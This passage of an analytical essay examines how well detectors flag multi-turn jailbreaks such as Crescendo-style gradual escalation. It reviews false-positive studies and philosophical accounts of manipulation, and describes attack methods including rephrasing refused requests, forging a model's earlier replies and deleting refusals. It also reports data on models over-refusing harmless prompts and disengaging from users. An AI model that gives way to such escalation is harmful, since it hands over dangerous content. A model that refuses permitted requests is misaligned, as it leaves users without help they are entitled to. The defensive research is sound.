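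That rate is low partly because Corll kept only conversations in which WildChat's labels marked every message as non-toxic, which probably removed much of the darker fiction. The program also can't follow a change of topic. It detected none of the attacks in a separate Crescendo-style set, because their language is innocuous. It rarely flags a harmless escalation as an attack, but only because it also misses gradual attacks.

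### Asking again after a mistaken refusal

Users often repeat their requests. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classified the user messages in WildChat and found that 26.5% retried an earlier request with feedback, and another 4.8% retried one without feedback. Few of these retries can have followed a refusal, since *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found refusals in fewer than 1% of WildChat replies. Most of these users were presumably trying to get a better answer.

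Recent models rarely refuse the harmless prompts in older tests. Jordan measured refusal rates of 0.4% to 2.8% on one such test, but 15.2% to 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless prompts that look dangerous. People with an awkwardly worded question therefore still have reason to try again. The model can make the exchange worse by repeating its refusal word for word, which leads users to either escalate or give up, according to *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026).

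Attackers respond to refusals in much the same way as harmless users. In real chat logs, *RAW* (2026) found a user who submitted the same yes-or-no question twice in one month. The user abandoned the first conversation, in which the model refused, and continued the second, in which it answered. Another user did the same with a well-known jailbreak text.

A detector that treats persistence as a sign of attack will catch some ordinary users. Corll's program blocks a conversation when its score reaches 0.7, and it adds 0.7 if a user sends four similar messages in a row, not counting very short ones, so repetition alone can trigger a block, whatever the messages are about. Hu and colleagues' training data includes 4,657 conversations in which an attacker rephrases a refused request from different angles until the model complies. They describe these conversations by the attacker's purpose, but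 a user whom the model has misunderstood may rephrase a request in the same way.

Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, studied such users. Their benchmark, CarryOnBench, starts with 398 requests that sound harmful but have a harmless purpose. In one, the user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, and is in fact taking a marketing course. From these the researchers simulated 5,970 conversations, each with two to six turns (they count single messages, so they report four to twelve). After the first request, each user message made one of seven moves:

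- explaining the purpose;
- asking again with the purpose stated;
- moving to a related harmless question;
- objecting to the refusal;
- rephrasing the request without new information;
- hesitating;
- acknowledging the reply.

The first three clarify the user's purpose. A language model wrote the messages to fit each conversation, and human raters judged 82% of a sample natural.

For each request, the researchers listed about 18 pieces of harmless information that the user needed. They measured how much of the list the model supplied, and had another model rate the harmfulness of every reply from 1 to 5. A conversation counts as harmful if any reply scored 4 or more. The table gives results for four of the 14 models tested.

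| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed information in the first reply | 20.2% | 31.4% | 23.2% | 30.6% |
| In a single reply, with the purpose stated at the start | 45.9% | 63.2% | 52.1% | 70.7% |
| After follow-ups that clarify nothing | 28.5% | 42.8% | 31.4% | 49.6% |
| After follow-ups that clarify the purpose | 49.9% | 65.4% | 57.4% | 75.2% |
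| Harmful first replies | 7.9% | 4.3% | 18.1% | 9.4% |
| Harmful conversations after clarification | 12.2% | 22.4% | 51.6% | 65.0% |

Clarifying helped on all 14 models. On 13 of them, it produced more of the needed information than stating the purpose at the start, but that comparison favours the longer conversations, which get credit for information supplied in any reply. The conversations without clarification are a better comparison because they had the same range of lengths.

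Explaining the purpose raised the amount of useful information in the next reply by 16.4 percentage points compared with the model's average. Objecting or only rephrasing lowered it by 7.1 points. Hesitating or merely acknowledging the reply lowered it by about 15 points. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that models become more cautious when users disengage, but a simpler explanation is that such messages give the model nothing to answer.

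The last two rows of the table matter most for detection. The users' purposes were all harmless, yet after they explained themselves, the model often gave a reply that the judge rated harmful. On Qwen3-Next-80B, the average worst rating rose from 1.5 to 3.9 with clarification. It also rose to 3.3 without any, so some of the increase comes from the number of replies, since a single bad reply is enough to raise the worst rating. Whatever the cause, these transcripts contain a refusal or an evasive answer, then a respectable reason from the user, then harmful text, and a successful jailbreak can contain the same things in the same order.

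### When only the tone escalates

A conversation can also become more hostile while the task stays the same. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, simulated users who asked for help with coding, facts, planning or writing, in English or Chinese. Over five turns, the user went from a neutral request to frustration, then insults, personal abuse and sustained abuse. The study covered eight models and 448 conversations, including 64 in which the user stayed frustrated without becoming insulting.

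Three other models checked each reply for hard disengagement, meaning a refusal to continue that offered no way to resume. They also checked for softer withdrawal, such as pausing until the user calmed down, and for any work on a task. The table shows the results for the fifth reply in each of the 48 escalating conversations per model.

| Model | Hard disengagement | Softer withdrawal | Some work on a task |
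|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.2% | 22.9% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3 Max | 27.1% | 35.4% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.8% | 25.0% | 22.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 87.5% | 14.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 64.6% | 16.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 29.2% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 6.2% | 79.2% |

Across all eight models, hard disengagement occurred in none of the replies in the first three turns, 4 of 384 at the fourth, and 62 of 384 at the fifth. The models may have been reacting to the accumulated abuse, or just to the last message, which was also the worst. Guey and colleagues did not test the last message alone, so we can't tell which from their results.

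The abusive user in these conversations wants working code or a travel plan. A Crescendo attacker is typically calm and formal, so a detector that treated rising hostility as a sign of manipulation would flag the abusive user instead of the attacker. Ending an abusive conversation may be a reasonable policy for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks.

### The gradient detector on real conversations

Sheta and colleagues measured how much harmless conversations of this kind affect a detector. They used GradSafe, which looks at a model's gradient, a list of numbers describing how to adjust the model's weights to make a particular reply more likely. GradSafe places the word "Sure" after a user's message, as if the model were about to agree, and calculates the gradient for that reply. Harmful requests tend to produce gradients that point in similar directions. Averaging the gradients of some known harmful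 prompts gives a reference direction, r, and a message with gradient g then gets the score

S = (g · r) / (|g| |r|)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. If there were only two weights and the reference were (3, 4), a message with gradient (4, 3) would score 0.96, and one with gradient (4, −3) would score 0. The real calculation uses the many weights on which harmful and harmless prompts differ most. It doesn't change the weights or require the model to write a reply.

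To apply this to conversations, the researchers slid a window over the user's messages, scored the text at each position and kept the highest score. A window of three covers a message and the two before it. They ran the detector on Llama 3.1 8B with 537 jailbreak conversations written by people. For comparison, they used two sets of benign conversations, with 183 synthetic ones about subjects such as cooking and travel, and 2,000 real ones chosen from WildChat to match the attacks in length.

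| Benign conversations | AUC | Flagged at the threshold chosen on synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 8.74% |
| WildChat | 0.76 | 90.85% |

These figures are for a window of three. The AUC fell by much less than the false-positive rate rose, because AUC depends only on whether attacks score higher than benign conversations. The real benign conversations scored so much higher than the synthetic ones that most crossed the old threshold, but the attacks still tended to score even higher.

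Length explains part of the difference. Most of the synthetic conversations had only two user messages, and the highest of ten scores tends to exceed the highest of two. Sheta and colleagues also found jailbreak texts among the WildChat conversations and left them in, so some of the flags were correct. They do not say how many they found, but jailbreaks would have to make up most of the sample to account for a rate above 90%. The remaining cause is that real conversations, unlike the synthetic ones, include exchanges that are emotionally intense, look like attacks or touch on subjects that safety policies cover.

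The best window was the shortest, at least on Llama. The table gives the AUC against the WildChat conversations.

| Window | Llama, attacks written by people | Llama, successful Crescendo | Qwen2.5-7B, attacks written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 message | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 2 messages | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 3 messages | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 7 messages | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Everything | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

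The detector worked best with a window of one, where the order of the messages has no effect, so its best result didn't depend on the conversation's shape. Even then, with the threshold set to allow 10% false positives, it found only 51% of the attacks written by people. On Qwen, the detector worked best when it used the whole conversation. But all the results on Qwen were close to chance, so this is weak evidence that extra text helps rather than dilutes the signal.

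Sheta and colleagues tried to fix the detector by removing directions typical of benign conversations from the gradients. In a pilot with 120 conversations of each kind, the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.70, so some of the gradient directions that mark an attack must also occur in ordinary conversation.

Qiu and Li got the opposite result on context with their own detector. They tested it on a collection whose benign conversations contain harmful vocabulary. Its false-positive rate fell from 51.2% to 22.0% when it read all the user's messages so far instead of only the current one. Earlier messages can show why a user chose an alarming word. An ordinary classifier they tested for comparison flagged every benign conversation in the collection, with or without the earlier messages.

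### A guardrail that adds up risk

Mishra and colleagues built a guardrail that does measure the course of a conversation. After each turn it updates three quantities:

- how far the conversation has moved from its opening subject;
- how much the model has disclosed about particular people, organisations and places, with more weight for sensitive details;
- whether the model is refusing less often than before.

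All three can rise in a harmless conversation. A chat may move from one subject to another, a user with a biography assignment may collect facts about a person, and a model may stop refusing after the user clears up a misunderstanding.

The simplest version adds the quantities together with fixed weights. It did very badly at separating 750 escalating attacks from 132 ordinary conversations, all with three user messages. Its AUC was 0.083, meaning that an ordinary conversation scored higher than an attack more than 90% of the time. The researchers explain that the first quantity responds to changes of subject, and ordinary users change the subject more than attackers do.

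Two other versions use a small neural network trained on examples. One of these has extra training to stop it from relying on features specific to one type of attack. For each version, the researchers chose a threshold that caught 90% of the attacks in a set of synthetic conversations. They then counted false alarms among two kinds of benign conversation: synthetic "twins" that match the attacks in topic and length, and about 1,000 ordinary chats from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations that users chose to share.

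| Version | Twins flagged | Ordinary chats flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 72.5% | 0% |
| Network | 42.5% | 20.0% |
| Network with extra training | 17.5% | 0% |

The fixed-weight version seems to raise no false alarms on the ordinary chats, but at the same threshold it flags nearly three-quarters of the harmless conversations that resemble attacks. The ordinary chats were also easier than real traffic because the researchers had removed every conversation with certain unsafe keywords, which might have excluded a student asking about overdoses.

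These rates are not very stable. With thresholds from an earlier set of synthetic conversations, the paper's text gives 11.6% for the network and 0% for the version with extra training, but its table gives 0% and 60%. When the researchers added two more types of attack to the training data, the two networks flagged 80% and 100% of the ordinary chats.

The researchers then chose new thresholds using the ordinary chats themselves. For the network with extra training, raising the threshold from 0.476 to 0.492 cut the false-positive rate from 100% to 0%. All 1,000 chats therefore scored within a band of 0.016, so a small shift in the scores could make the guardrail flag all of them instead of none. The paper also reports that this change raised detection from 90% to 100%. If both figures describe the same attacks, that cannot be right, because raising the threshold cannot increase the number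 of attacks detected.

A network that catches 90% of synthetic attacks can also miss most attacks written by people. When Mishra and colleagues applied the plain network to 750 human-written attacks without changing its threshold, it flagged only 20.7% of them. The threshold was too high for the new conversations, whereas Sheta and colleagues had found theirs far too low.

### How many alarms would be right?

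Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is an attack and that a detector catches 90% of attacks. Let p be the share of conversations that are attacks, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. The share of flags that are right is

pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

The table works this out for several false-positive rates.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per 1,000 conversations | Attacks caught per 1,000 | Flags that are right |
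|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 199.8 | 0.9 | 0.4% |
| 11.6% | 115.9 | 0.9 | 0.8% |
| 0.3% | 3.0 | 0.9 | 23% |
| 0.09% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |

At 11.6%, there are about 129 false alarms for every attack caught. A company could not block all those users, and it would need many reviewers to read the flagged conversations.

Testing a detector on 1,000 benign conversations is not enough to establish a very low false-positive rate, even if it raises no false alarms. If the true false-positive rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 1,000 independent conversations is (1 − f)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is still about 5% when f is 0.3%, so by the usual standard the test cannot rule out a rate that high. At that rate, only 23% of the flags would be right. To show that at least half of them are right, a detector would need to raise no false alarms in about 3,300 benign conversations.

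Attacks may also be rarer than one in 1,000. Mishra and colleagues used labels from an automatic moderation system to search 200,000 English conversations in WildChat for escalating attacks, and found 59, or about one in 3,400. At that rate, only 8% of flags would be right if the false-positive rate were 0.3%. The moderation system probably missed politely worded attacks, so the true number could be considerably higher.

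False alarms also fall unevenly on users. Suppose 2% of benign conversations resemble attacks as closely as the synthetic twins do, and the guardrail flags 17.5% of those and none of the others. Its overall false-positive rate would be only 0.35%, but more than one in six people whose sensitive question develops in steps would get a warning or a refusal.

### What a fair test would include

The benign half of a test should come from real traffic, since synthetic conversations badly misled Sheta and colleagues about their threshold. Real logs contain some attacks, but removing them with an automatic filter also removes the harmless conversations that look dangerous. Mishra and colleagues filtered by keyword and Corll by toxicity label. Yan and colleagues generated their benign conversations, then replaced any in which one of three safety classifiers flagged a turn. Their benign set therefore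 contained only conversations that passed the same classifiers that had supplied their detector's training labels. Human readers would have to do this sorting instead, and they would sometimes disagree.

Benign conversations and attacks should also have the same distribution of lengths and cover the same sensitive subjects, including medicine, weapons history, computer security and crime fiction. Otherwise a detector could do well by counting messages or recognising topics, and its score wouldn't show whether it can distinguish a pharmacology lesson from an attempt to get help poisoning someone.

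Finally, many of the benign test conversations should actually escalate. Hu and colleagues argue that natural safe conversations rarely resemble jailbreaks in structure, so they generated examples that do. They give no figures for this, and *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that real jailbreak conversations were not significantly more complex than ordinary ones. Complexity is only one aspect of structure, so both could be right. If harmless escalation is rare, a random sample of traffic will contain too few examples to measure. Testers would then need to collect them deliberately, from sources such as tutoring services or writing communities, and report the false-positive rate for each kind separately. To estimate the rate across all traffic, they could weight each kind's rate by how often that kind occurs.

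Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet measured false alarms on classroom tutoring, where a detector would most likely process conversations like the pharmacy student's.

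## Does manipulation require someone who intends it?

Testers who count a flagged tutoring session as a false alarm assume that the student was not manipulating the model. That assumption is safe if manipulation depends on what a person is trying to do. But if manipulation depends only on how messages affect the model, a student could manipulate it by accident, and the alarm might be correct.

Philosophers have mostly discussed this question in relation to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) says they usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion. Its examples of manipulation include guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure and exaggerating the advantages of a choice. Philosophers don't generally agree on a definition that covers all of these, and the Journal of Practical Ethics has devoted a special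 issue to a debate between two rival views.

The question is hard partly because "intent" can refer to different things. A user may intend just to get an answer, to get it by misleading the model, or to use it to hurt someone. Accounts of manipulation differ on which of these intentions matter, if any.

### Three senders, one transcript

Suppose a nursing student, a worried parent and a person planning to harm someone each send a model the same five messages, word for word, and get the same answers. The student is preparing for an exam, and the parent has found an open bottle at home. Like the pharmacy student's questions, the messages lead up to how much of a common painkiller is dangerous, and none of them mentions a purpose.

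A content-based mark has to classify them all the same way, as it does the pharmacy student and the poisoner. Whether that classification can be right for everyone depends on what manipulation is.

### Does a manipulator get around reason?

Manipulation is often defined as influence that bypasses the other person's reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this definition is very narrow, since people still think about what to do when someone nags them or makes them feel guilty. Defining manipulation as any non-rational influence is too broad, because that would include dressing well for a job interview.

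Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, examines a view that manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities. These are the abilities to revise beliefs logically, weigh options against one's values, take in new information and act on one's own judgement. Gorin's formal statement of this view describes only a process of influence. His informal statement adds that the influencer acts intentionally, but the view could drop that condition.

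The foot-in-the-door technique fits this view fairly well. Having answered questions about soap is a poor reason to let a team of strangers go through one's cupboards, so the increase in agreement probably came from something other than good reasoning.

Gradual escalation is harder to classify. A series of questions that a nursing course would cover is some evidence that a nursing student is asking. A model reasons well if it becomes more willing to answer because of that evidence, and badly if it becomes more willing only because the transcript already contains a lot of related text. Both judgments hold whether the sender is a student or a poisoner. On this view, whether escalation counts as manipulation depends on what happens in the model, which may be the same for all three senders.

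Gorin rejects the view with a series of cases. In one, a politician who doubts that God exists quotes Scripture to win over religious voters. The voters conclude that the politician is like them and deserves their support. The plan relies on their ability to draw that conclusion, so it does not bypass their reason.

Gorin argues that manipulation need not subvert a person's reason, and he offers a counterexample for each of several meanings of "subvert". One meaning is causing a state, such as fear, in which a person cannot think properly. But a doctor who wants a patient to decline a treatment can manipulate the patient without causing such a state, by truthfully saying that 10% of patients die rather than that 90% survive. The doctor only exploits a bias that the patient already had. Another meaning is stopping people from doing what they have reason to do. Gorin describes someone who plans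 to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months' time, and who spends those months giving sensible advice and sound arguments to earn the friend's trust. The planner then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks the friend was manipulated all along, although every piece of advice was good and the friend had good reason to follow it.

One possible reply is that the friend did make a mistake in believing that the adviser was honest. Gorin answers that the planned lie would have been a reason to withhold trust, but that this reason disappears because the adviser never tells the lie. That is not fully convincing, since a person who is planning to deceive you is untrustworthy whether or not the plan succeeds. One could also reply that the two months of advice were only preparation for manipulation, as buying a ladder is preparation for a burglary.

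The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes recent work by Massimo Renzo, who accepts that manipulators use their targets' reason rather than bypassing it. In his view, they interfere with a person's efforts to respond to reasons, so that the person does the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. This keeps a link between manipulation and bad reasoning, but Renzo also requires the interference to be intentional. Gorin's later definition of manipulation, influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, also requires intent.

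Gorin's case of the planned lie resembles an attack that builds rapport before making its real request. Every message is true and helpful, and an honest adviser could have sent the same ones. If Gorin is right about this case, a person can manipulate someone without the text showing any sign of it.

### Hidden influence and trickery

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue that manipulation is distinctive because it is hidden. They define manipulating people as "intentionally and covertly influencing their decision-making" by exploiting their vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if its targets are not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Their definition therefore depends on the target's awareness as well as the manipulator's intent.

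Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation can be open. In one of his cases, a worker keeps drinking in front of a rival who is a recovering alcoholic, hoping the rival will relapse and miss out on a promotion. The worker makes no secret of this. Klenk also argues that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation as soon as the target noticed it, so whether a car salesman manipulated a customer would depend on how alert the customer was.

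That second objection is weaker than it looks. Susser and colleagues write that trying to hide an influence is central to manipulation, and that the attempt succeeds only if the target remains unaware. An alert customer can therefore defeat the salesman's attempt, but it is still an attempt to manipulate. The open drinker is a harder case for them, because the drinker didn't try to hide anything.

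In a foot-in-the-door attempt, both requests are visible, but the user hides the plan that connects them. In gradual escalation, the user likewise hides the goal while each step is visible. However, most people who ask a question don't announce the next one, and many haven't thought of it yet. The nursing student and the parent don't think to mention their purpose, while the person planning harm may leave it out so that the model won't refuse, but both omissions look the same in a transcript.

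Trickery accounts focus on the state that the manipulator tries to produce. Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) compares manipulation to adjusting three psychological levers in another person: belief, desire and emotion. Each has its own norms. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what people think they have reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. On this account, manipulating people means trying to make them fall short of these norms.

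Noggle judges influence by the norms the influencer believes in, because this makes manipulation parallel to lying. I lie if I tell you something I believe is false, even if it turns out to be true, and in the same way I act manipulatively if I try to make you angrier than I think you should be, even if your anger was justified. By this standard, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not manipulating anyone, though Noggle adds that this may be worse than manipulation.

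Werner argues in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024) that such accounts must consider whether the influencer's beliefs about what is ideal for the other person are valid. Some other philosophers would instead use an objective standard, under which a sincere racist could count as a manipulator.

On Noggle's account, a foot-in-the-door attempt is manipulative if the user thinks that answering the first request gives the model no reason to answer the second, but hopes the model will treat it as a reason. A user who sincerely thinks that the second request is no worse than the first, and that a model which answers one should answer the other, is not manipulating the model, because they are offering what seems to them a good argument. Likewise, someone who escalates gradually so that the model won't refuse is manipulating it if they believe it ought to refuse, but not if they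 sincerely believe that the refusal is a mistake.

Noggle rejects any definition based on a list of manipulative methods. The same procedure can be brainwashing or therapy, and the same appeal to feeling can be exploitation or moral persuasion, depending on the aim. A list of cues like TRACE's could therefore help to find manipulation but could not define it. Judging a conversation would require knowing what the user thinks the model should do, what the user expects it to do without the messages, and how the user expects the messages to change that. Noggle thinks such things are so hard to find out about strangers that manipulation is a poor candidate for blame and punishment. He would rather encourage people to examine their own intentions, but this offers little help to a company running a guardrail.

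### Pressure and carelessness

Nagging and emotional blackmail need not trick anyone, since their targets usually know exactly what the other person wants. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described this kind of manipulation in a 1986 book on informed consent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. In their example, a doctor makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best choice but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The pressure makes refusing awkward, but a person could still reasonably refuse.

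Some authors add that the pressure must be deliberate and calculated. Without that condition, the account describes only the patient's situation, which would have been the same with a doctor who was just bad at hiding irritation. Most philosophers who discuss pressure treat it as only one form of manipulation, so it does not have to explain every case.

The foot-in-the-door technique might work partly through pressure, because refusing someone you have just helped is awkward. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because many people in Freedman and Fraser's second experiment agreed to the larger request even though a different person had made the small one. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists a related tactic, in which the manipulator first does someone a small favour so that they feel obliged. This is closer to the reciprocity condition in the Wharton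 study than to foot-in-the-door, where the target does the favour.

Gradual escalation, as in Crescendo, involves little visible pressure. The messages are polite, and the user never suggests that refusing would have bad consequences. Repeating a refused request looks more like nagging, and a reader can see the repetition in the transcript unless the user has deleted it. Pressure is the form of manipulation that a content-based mark is most likely to capture, but Crescendo, the best-known multi-turn attack, hardly uses it.

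Klenk's own account does not require an intention to mislead. On this account, a person acts manipulatively if two conditions hold:

- the person aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method;
- the person disregards whether that method reveals any reasons the other might have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The test is whether the person would have chosen the same method even if it had revealed no reasons. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* treats manipulation as negligence, defined by what manipulators fail to care about rather than what they set out to do. People can therefore manipulate others without thinking of themselves as doing so. Marcia Baron similarly argues that it is enough to aim to get one's way and be reckless about how, even if one is unaware of having that aim. Kate Manne describes a woman who, without consciously meaning to, makes her neglectful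 relatives feel guilty by giving them extravagant presents.

Someone who opens with a small request only because research shows that it works meets Klenk's conditions for manipulation. A Crescendo attacker also meets them, because the attacker chooses each step for its effect and would switch to any other order that worked better. A teacher who starts a pupil on an easy exercise does not meet them if the reason is that it makes the point of the harder one clear.

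This account may wrongly count the nursing student as a manipulator. She wants the model to answer, so she arguably meets the first condition. She has probably never considered whether her questions give the model reasons to answer, so on a strict reading she also meets the second. One could reply that a plain question already reveals a reason, since it shows that someone wants to know. Klenk accepts that his definition is broad and covers much ordinary selling, and he does not treat manipulation as wrong in itself. But if the definition covers most questions people ask chatbots, it cannot be used to pick out attacks.

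Defining manipulation as carelessness does have an advantage when the sender is a program. In most of the experiments on Crescendo, another language model wrote the user's messages. Such a program may have no intentions in the ordinary sense, but anyone can inspect the rule it uses to choose messages. If it keeps whatever wording gets an answer, it is indifferent to reasons in the way Klenk describes.

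The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the same difficulty with algorithms that learn to influence people. We could say that manipulation never requires intent, that such algorithms don't manipulate, or that they manipulate only in a looser sense. We could also hold the designer responsible for not taking enough care. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that in many cases of algorithmic curation no manipulative intention or attitude can be found, and concludes that manipulation is the wrong concept for them. Jailbreak programs are easier to classify than social media feeds, because someone built them to overcome refusals.

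### Which accounts apply to a model?

The philosophers discussed here were writing about human targets, and some of their definitions depend on that more than others.

Susser and colleagues' definition is the one that depends most on whether models are conscious, because it requires that the target not be consciously aware of the influence. If models are not conscious, every influence on them meets this condition. One could instead use a functional test, such as whether the model identifies the influence in its reasoning. Some models in the Wharton study identified persuasion tactics, and they complied much less often when they did. The functional test therefore measures something that affects a model's behaviour, but it is a different condition from the original.

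Only part of Noggle's account applies easily to language models. A model can have false information or give too much weight to something irrelevant, which resembles faults of belief and attention. It is much less clear that a model has emotions that could be inappropriate or desires that could conflict with its judgement. However, Noggle defines manipulation as an attempt, so a user who believes that a model can feel guilty and tries to make it do so has acted manipulatively even if the model feels nothing.

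Pressure requires a target who has something to lose by refusing. A patient who refuses a doctor's request may end up with an unpleasant relationship with that doctor. A chat model that keeps nothing between conversations has no such relationship to protect, though its training may have taught it to behave as if it did. Whether to call that pressure or imitation of people under pressure is partly a matter of terminology.

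Among the accounts that concern the target, the idea that manipulation subverts reason applies best to language models. Gorin's list of rational capacities includes neither consciousness nor feeling, and models that reason before answering can do much of what is on it. Klenk wrote in 2021 that most AI systems could not understand causes, let alone reasons, and that this made it hard for them to influence people without manipulating them. That judgement no longer fits models that construct and check long arguments. Klenk's definition also requires very little of the target, because both of its conditions concern the influencer.

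Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous. If they are right, manipulation does not require a loss of autonomy, so we can ask whether someone has manipulated a model without first deciding whether the model has any autonomy to lose.

The distinction between changing someone's beliefs and changing their situation is harder to draw for models than for people. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, uses an example from Joel Rudinow in which a man wants a psychiatric clinic to admit him. When the admitting officer refuses, the man stages a scene on a water tower, and the police, believing he is suicidal, bring him to the clinic. The man has changed what the police believe, but he has changed only the situation of the officer, who was never fooled and now has to admit him. A user who forges a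 model's earlier replies or deletes its refusals also seems to be changing the situation. But a chat model's situation consists almost entirely of text, which is also its only source of information about what has happened in the conversation. The edit therefore changes the model's situation, as the man did to the officer, and also misleads it, as he did to the police.

### The argument, premise by premise

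The case of the three senders supports an argument with two branches.

1. The three transcripts are identical.
2. A content-based mark depends only on the transcript, so it gives all three the same verdict.
3. If manipulation depends on intent, one sender may be manipulating the model while another is not.
4. Therefore, if manipulation depends on intent, no content-based mark can define it.
5. If manipulation depends only on how the influence works, the three cases are alike.
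6. Therefore, if manipulation depends only on how the influence works, a content-based mark could define it.

The first premise is true by stipulation, but real conversations rarely satisfy it. People with different purposes usually word their questions differently and ask different things next, so a transcript often contains evidence of their intent. The argument about definition still holds, because a single possible exception is enough to refute a definition.

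The second premise follows from the definition of a content-based mark. A company may be able to tell the senders apart in other ways, such as by their account history, but then it is no longer reading only the transcript.

The third premise depends on which kind of intent matters. All three senders intend to get an answer, so if that were enough for manipulation, the verdict would be the same for each. If manipulation requires an intention to mislead, the verdicts can differ. For example, if all three begin with the same sentence claiming to be a nursing student, the student is telling the truth and the other two are lying.

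Step 4 rules out using the mark to define manipulation, but the mark can still be evidence of it, as a fever is evidence of infection even though people can have either one without the other. Suppose that finding gradual escalation raises the probability of manipulation from 0.1% to 3%. The three senders would each get the same 3%, which is reasonable because the cases can't be told apart. A definition based on the mark would have to classify all three the same way, so if their intentions differ, it would misclassify at least one.

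The fifth premise is weaker than it looks, because "how the influence works" could include more than what happens inside the model. Suppose the questions lead the model to treat the sender as someone with a medical or family reason to ask. That is true of the student and the parent but false of the person planning harm. If manipulation means causing a false belief, only the last case is manipulation, even if intentions don't matter. The premise holds only if "how the influence works" covers just the messages and the model's processing of them.

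The step from 5 to 6 also needs an addition. The same messages might work on one model by giving it good evidence and on another by filling its context with related text. On a third, the first four messages might have no effect because the model would have answered the last question without them. The transcript would look the same in all three cases. A content-based mark could therefore define manipulation only for a particular model whose responses are already known, and learning those responses takes experiments on path dependence.

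Even then, calling all three cases manipulation would awkwardly imply that the student manipulated a model just by studying. Noggle wanted to avoid definitions that let people act manipulatively without knowing it, because it makes little sense to forbid what people cannot tell they are doing. One solution is to distinguish acting manipulatively from being manipulated, since a conversation might lead a model into a bad answer even if nobody did anything wrong. Klenk observes that philosophers have written almost exclusively about manipulative action and very little about manipulated behaviour. Work on manipulated behaviour would be more useful to a company that wants to protect its model without accusing its users.

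The table shows what each account implies for the original three senders, who make no claim about themselves.

| Account | Can the verdicts differ? |
|---|---|
| Bypassing or subverting reason | Only if leading the model to a false conclusion counts as subverting its reason |
| Hidden influence | Yes, if one sender is concealing a plan and another is not |
| Trickery | Yes, if only one sender means to lead the model astray |
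| Pressure | Only if the pressure has to be deliberate |
| Careless influence | Yes, if the senders chose their messages for different reasons |

Manipulation may also depend on both intent and method without requiring either. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, holds that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions captures it. In his view, an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how many typical features it has, such as an intention to operate people like mechanisms, a lack of transparency and the exploitation of weaknesses. The person planning harm might then be more manipulative than the student, with no sharp line between them. A transcript could show some of these features, and a detector's score might suit such a concept better than a yes-or-no verdict. But two identical transcripts would still get the same score, even if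 one conversation was more manipulative than the other.

Most of the accounts give intent some role, and the exceptions classify an accidental influence as manipulation. The first branch of the argument is therefore stronger. Under the ordinary concept of manipulation, a pattern in the transcript is best treated as evidence.

### Manipulating a model and wanting a harmful answer

Even if only one of the three senders is manipulating the model, it may not be the one planning harm. That person may have no strategy. Someone who doesn't know that the model might refuse could ask the five questions in that order simply because each answer raises the next question. The parent may have asked directly in an earlier conversation and been refused. If the parent then plans a series of small steps to get past the refusal, Klenk would probably classify the parent as the manipulator. Noggle might not,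 if the parent sincerely believes that the model ought to answer. But if the parent also falsely claims to be a nurse, that lie is manipulation on Noggle's account too.

| | Wants nothing the model should refuse | Wants a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulates the model | A parent who invents a nursing job to get past a mistaken refusal | An attacker who plans a gradual escalation |
| Does not manipulate it | A student who asks questions in the order of a course | Someone who asks for harmful instructions outright |

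Every case in this table could easily happen. The models in the Wharton study often complied with direct requests, so a person who wants a harmful answer does not always need to manipulate the model. An act can also be manipulation even if its purpose is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Most people would call that justified, but it is still manipulation. A safety researcher who runs Crescendo to find a model's weaknesses is in a similar position.

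Hu and colleagues describe their test data using the phrase "adversarial intent", which could mean that a user wants something harmful or that the user is trying to get around the model's refusals. Only a detector trained to find the second kind of intent should flag the parent who pretends to be a nurse.

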